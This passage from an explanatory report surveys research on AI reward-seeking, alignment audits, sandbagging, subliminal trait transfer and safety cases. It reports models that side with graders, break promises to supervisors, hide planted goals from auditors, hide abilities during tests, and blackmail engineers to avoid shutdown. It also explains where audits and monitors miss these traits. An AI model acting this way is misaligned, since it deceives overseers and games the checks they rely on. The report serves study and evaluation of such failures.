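4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks. If each copy leaned towards the style it believed the grader liked, the model was following the grader.

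The test used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. In conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as users against leadership, later versions behaved much like earlier ones.

The researchers also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. One copy of each version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and another believed the reverse.

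| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had made it more honest.

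The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. None of the versions was the finished o3. When the researchers deliberately trained models to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party, though it was least reliable for the model trained to please users.

Even a perfectly accurate judge gives full marks both to a model whose goal is to do the task and to one whose goal is to score well. AI critics and debates make scoring more accurate, but they can't distinguish two models whose answers are equally good. Checking the reasoning steps helps only if the model writes down its real reasons. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled training episodes,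 even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

The experiment leaves open whether better judging would reduce reward-seeking, because the researchers did not compare accurate graders with inaccurate ones. Another of their results suggests that it might. They tested two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files, after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them with a grader that could be cheated. Beliefs about the grader shifted gpt-oss-120b's choice of coding style by 33 percentage points before that training and by 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. Training with a grader that rewards cheating may therefore teach a model to attend more to graders in general.

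### The case for accurate judging

Some researchers expect accurate judging during training to prevent such tendencies. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Buhl and colleagues, who argue that training with debate could help produce honest AI systems. The general argument is that a model benefits from studying the grader only where the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, training should do little to favour models that guess at the grader's preferences.

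The experiments by Wen, Chandna and Kenton and their colleagues fit this argument, since more accurate judging led to more correct answers in each. But none of them measured whether the model was following the grader or the purpose of the task, and it could be doing either even when every answer is right. The argument also shows only that reward-seeking would earn nothing extra under an accurate grader, not that training would remove it. Working out what the grader rewards works on almost any task, so a model might learn to do that more easily than it learns the separate purpose of each task. Højmark and colleagues think this is why more reinforcement learning tends to increase reward-seeking.

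Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a weak judge and the other with the same judge assisted by a critic. They could then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to both copies. If the copy trained with the critic sided with the grader less often, better judging would have changed what the model learned to pursue as well as how many answers it got right.

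## Auditing models whose training gave them hidden traits

An alignment audit is a structured search for unwanted goals or tendencies in a trained model, including goals behind its good answers. Auditors may study the model's training data and internal activity as well as its answers. To test whether audits work, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, then ask people who don't know about the trait to find it.

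### A model trained to exploit its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the goal of exploiting errors in reward models, which predict how people would rate an answer.

1. They trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One supposed error was overrating recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong.
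2. They trained the model to exploit most of these errors in its answers.
3. They tested it on the remaining errors. It exploited those too, although training had never rewarded it for doing so.
4. They trained it not to reveal the goal when someone asked.

The third step is the best evidence that the model had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits. A user who received a strange recipe would not see the goal behind it. Someone who collected hundreds of answers might list several odd habits and still not know what connected them or which others to expect.

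Four teams then had three days to search the model for worrying behaviour and its cause, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) and its training data. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. All three teams with fuller access found the goal, the fastest in about 90 minutes, and the fourth did not.

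The successful teams used several methods. One was a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, which researchers label by looking at the text that triggers them. Teams also searched the training data, where the invented documents openly described reward models' errors. A third was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to keep the goal secret only when writing as the assistant.

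### Why one failed team is weak evidence

The fourth team's failure is only weak evidence that it failed because it had less access. If access made no difference, the teams were equally able and exactly one of them was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

The fourth team's failure is also weak evidence of how often teams without access would fail. By the same bound that applies to checking a single file, one failure shows with 95% confidence only that such teams succeed less than 95% of the time. The fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others. And because the other teams had both the weights and the training data, we can't tell from the comparison which of the two mattered.

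If fuller access raised a team's chance of success from 25% to 75%, the sample size formula for fairness audits would require about 12 teams with access and 12 without. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) calls recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics "near-impossible". People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round.

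### AI agents as auditors

Researchers can have AI agents repeat the same audit from scratch. Anthropic built an agent that could chat with the model from the Marks experiment, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. Working alone, the agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and it often fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

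If attempts were independent, just four would include at least one success 43% of the time. Running many agents didn't bring the success rate close to 100% because it is hard to recognise the right finding among the wrong ones. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to the agent's successes. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so its success rates may be lower on an unfamiliar model.

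For a broader test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely admitted to the behaviour. An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. It ended each audit with ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

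| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | What the tool used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many passages for the model to continue | Text only | 58.0% |
| A helper that had the model write users' messages | Text only | 53.2% |
| A tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | Internal activity | 22.3% |

Access to internal activity helped much less than the Marks experiment might suggest. On one group of models, the five tools that used this access raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the groups that were hardest to audit, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points. The honesty tool made audits worse because it led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

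*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new version of the honesty tool found 83–91% of the planted behaviours in two groups of AuditBench models, compared with 42–44% for an agent without it. The poor results in the table are therefore partly due to the particular tools used.

The AuditBench agent also lacked the models' training data, which had been so useful in the Marks experiment. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits through conversation alone missed a planted political loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the model favoured. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data did flag some of the planted items.

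### Audits that accuse harmless models

AuditBench credits an agent for one right guess even if it also makes nine wrong ones. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, so it can't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. In the terms used earlier for human reviewers, it measures $s$, the share of faults caught, but not $f$, the share of sound cases that the reviewer spoils.

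*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which the UK AI Security Institute and its partners used five models, two that were sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test) and three that were harmless. The auditing team had 160 person-hours and could examine the models' internal activity as well as their answers. It correctly identified one sandbagger, but missed the other and accused all three harmless models of sandbagging.

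In a second phase, the team could also train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, where coin tosses would average 2.5. Taylor and colleagues caution that a single team gives no statistical guarantee, and this caution applies equally to the team that failed in the Marks experiment. Still, this is a clear example of auditors drawing the wrong conclusions despite having access to a model's internals.

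### A trait passed on through lists of numbers

In the Marks experiment, anyone who found the right training documents could read about the errors the model was exploiting. But training data can also pass on a trait that none of its items mentions. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with one model as the "teacher" and another as the "student":

1. The researchers instructed the teacher to love owls.
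2. They gave it short lists of numbers and asked it to continue them.
3. They checked the replies one by one and discarded any that contained something other than numbers in the requested format.
4. They trained the student on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it named the owl much more often than before.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the teacher and student are language models with only two internal settings, $a$ and $b$, which start at 0 in both models. The numbers a model writes depend on $a + b$, and its liking for owls depends on $a$ alone. Making the teacher love owls raises its $a$ to 1, so its $a + b$ is also 1. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers raises both of the student's settings equally, until each is 0.5. Because its $a$ is now 0.5, the student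 has half the teacher's liking for owls, even though it has seen nothing about them.

This works reliably only if the student starts from the same model as the teacher. In a different model, the numbers might depend on $b$ and some other setting, so learning to match the teacher's numbers would leave $a$ unchanged.

The same reasoning applies to a model with billions of settings, as long as the changes are small. Let $\delta$ be the change in settings that turned the starting model into the teacher, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs respond to each setting. If training reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, the student's first step is proportional to $J^\top J\delta$. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

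$$\delta^\top J^\top J\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the training prompts are about. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result. This doesn't guarantee that the student will pick up a noticeable amount of any particular trait.

In their experiments, the liking for owls passed between models with the same starting point but not from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that transfer is most consistent between models with a shared origin but can also happen between different models when the training prompts cover a wide range of subjects. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that such broad data often still contains faint traces of the trait that people or AI judges can spot,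 which may explain why it affects unrelated models. The paper also reports weak transfer of the original kind between models with different starting points.

### What a record of origin adds

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a skill could pass between models in the same way. They trained a teacher to count how often a letter appears in a string of words, which it then did correctly 97.6% of the time. The teacher then answered 11,000 everyday requests unrelated to letter counting, and the researchers removed any request or answer containing words related to letter counting or spelling. The original model, without the letter-counting training, wrote a second set of answers to the same 11,000 requests.

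| Model | Letter-counting questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Before training on either set | 27.3% |
| Trained on answers from the original model | 26.6% |
| Trained on answers from the letter-counting teacher | 44.1% |

The requests and training settings were the same for both sets, so the improvement came from the model that wrote the answers. A developer reading the answers one at a time would find replies to everyday requests in both sets, but a record of which model wrote each set would identify the one from the letter-counting teacher. The filter checked for words, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a careful reader could have told the sets apart, but that reader would have needed to know what to look for.

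Harmful traits can spread as well as harmless ones like better letter counting. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on lists of numbers from a teacher model that cheated at a computer chess game. These models tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without that training.

A record of origin is mainly useful after someone discovers an unwanted trait in a model, because the record doesn't show which traits the teacher has. The developer can then look up every model trained on that model's outputs and test those first. Without the record, the developer would have to test every model that might have used the data.

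The record should also include how the developer trained the student, because a data set that looks safe in one test may affect a model that another team trains differently. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same kind of data, about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training could adjust all of its weights freely, and 87% of the time when training could make only a very restricted kind of change. With 500,000 lists, the unrestricted method also passed on the trait strongly.

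### When training resembles the test

Interpreting a model's test scores also requires knowing what the model learned from. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. The test averaged the rate of misconduct over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

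The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI behaves well. They also tried conversations in which a person facing a dilemma asks the AI for advice. The table gives the size of each data set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
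| Dilemmas like the test, with good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good conduct and better ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Anthropic ran a separate automated audit that covers a broader range of misconduct. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misconduct on that audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall result on an older version of it. A developer who saw only the last two rows might consider the two data sets equally good and prefer the advice only because it is smaller.

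Training on cases that resemble a test can therefore make things worse for the people who rely on it. The score improves, the wider problem remains and the test can no longer detect it. Anthropic released two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, after training them partly on such dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. (Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in other ways as well, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.)

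The quality of the advice strongly affected misconduct on the test. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave. When the researchers left out that step, misconduct was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues think that explaining why an action is right works better than only showing the action. This fits their results, but they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. They also don't claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to exploit its grader if training rewarded that.

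Anthropic ran both the training and the audit, and the audit covers a limited set of situations. The comparison still shows that a score of 1% means little on its own, because an outsider would also need to know what was in the training data to tell which model had learned something general.

### Planted traits and natural ones

Most evidence about audits comes from traits that researchers planted, and these may be easier to find than traits that arise by accident. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the internal activity of 33 models before and after special training. The differences often revealed the subject of that training, even when the models processed unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many subjects and goals, so it would probably leave much weaker traces.

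Planting a trait can also make it harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out that narrow training can damage a model's other abilities. In a set of 19 small models, one interpretability tool revealed the planted habit more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Taylor and colleagues add that a model trained directly to hide an ability doesn't need to reason about it in writing, so auditors lose a clue that a naturally deceptive model might give them. But a naturally deceptive model might also adapt when auditors try to expose it.

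*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies strange behaviour found in models' responses to ordinary requests, rather than planted traits. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. Misleading input names caused most of these errors. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 answers.

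The researchers then asked AI agents to predict whether changes of this kind would alter a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that describe the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted traits, but none improved the predictions for either of the two main models tested.

The tools usually detected both the feature of the request and the behaviour, but rarely connected the two. In cases where the feature caused the behaviour, one tool's descriptions made that link explicit only 0.6% of the time. The tools may still be useful in audits, because predicting the effect of a changed word is a different task from finding a hidden goal. But the result is a reason not to assume that success with planted traits will carry over.

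Agents in AuditBench had similar trouble interpreting internal evidence. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, which was a useful clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

### Evidence about how the developer works

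Even a good audit examines one model at one time, under conditions the auditors chose. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied heavily on tests of what the model could do. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests cannot justify using a system capable of severe harm without supporting evidence about the developer's process and organisation.

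This draws on established practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and medical devices, where regulators and engineers don't rely on product tests alone. An aircraft maker, for instance, also has to show how it controls design changes and who checks the work.

The argument fits the experiments on AI models well. A score on a dilemma test is hard to interpret without a record of whether the developer trained the model on similar dilemmas. A clean sample of training data is less reassuring if nobody recorded which model wrote it. Because of a faulty set-up, Anthropic's security tests ran on an open internet connection. A routine check before each test could have caught the fault without any knowledge of the model's goals.

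Barrett and colleagues argue by analogy and don't measure how much process evidence would improve decisions about AI. Such evidence can also mislead if the developer controls all of it, as happened when officials gave the Commonwealth Ombudsman false information about Robodebt. An outside auditor would need to compare the developer's account with original records, such as training logs and the results of failed tests, and to question the staff who produced them.
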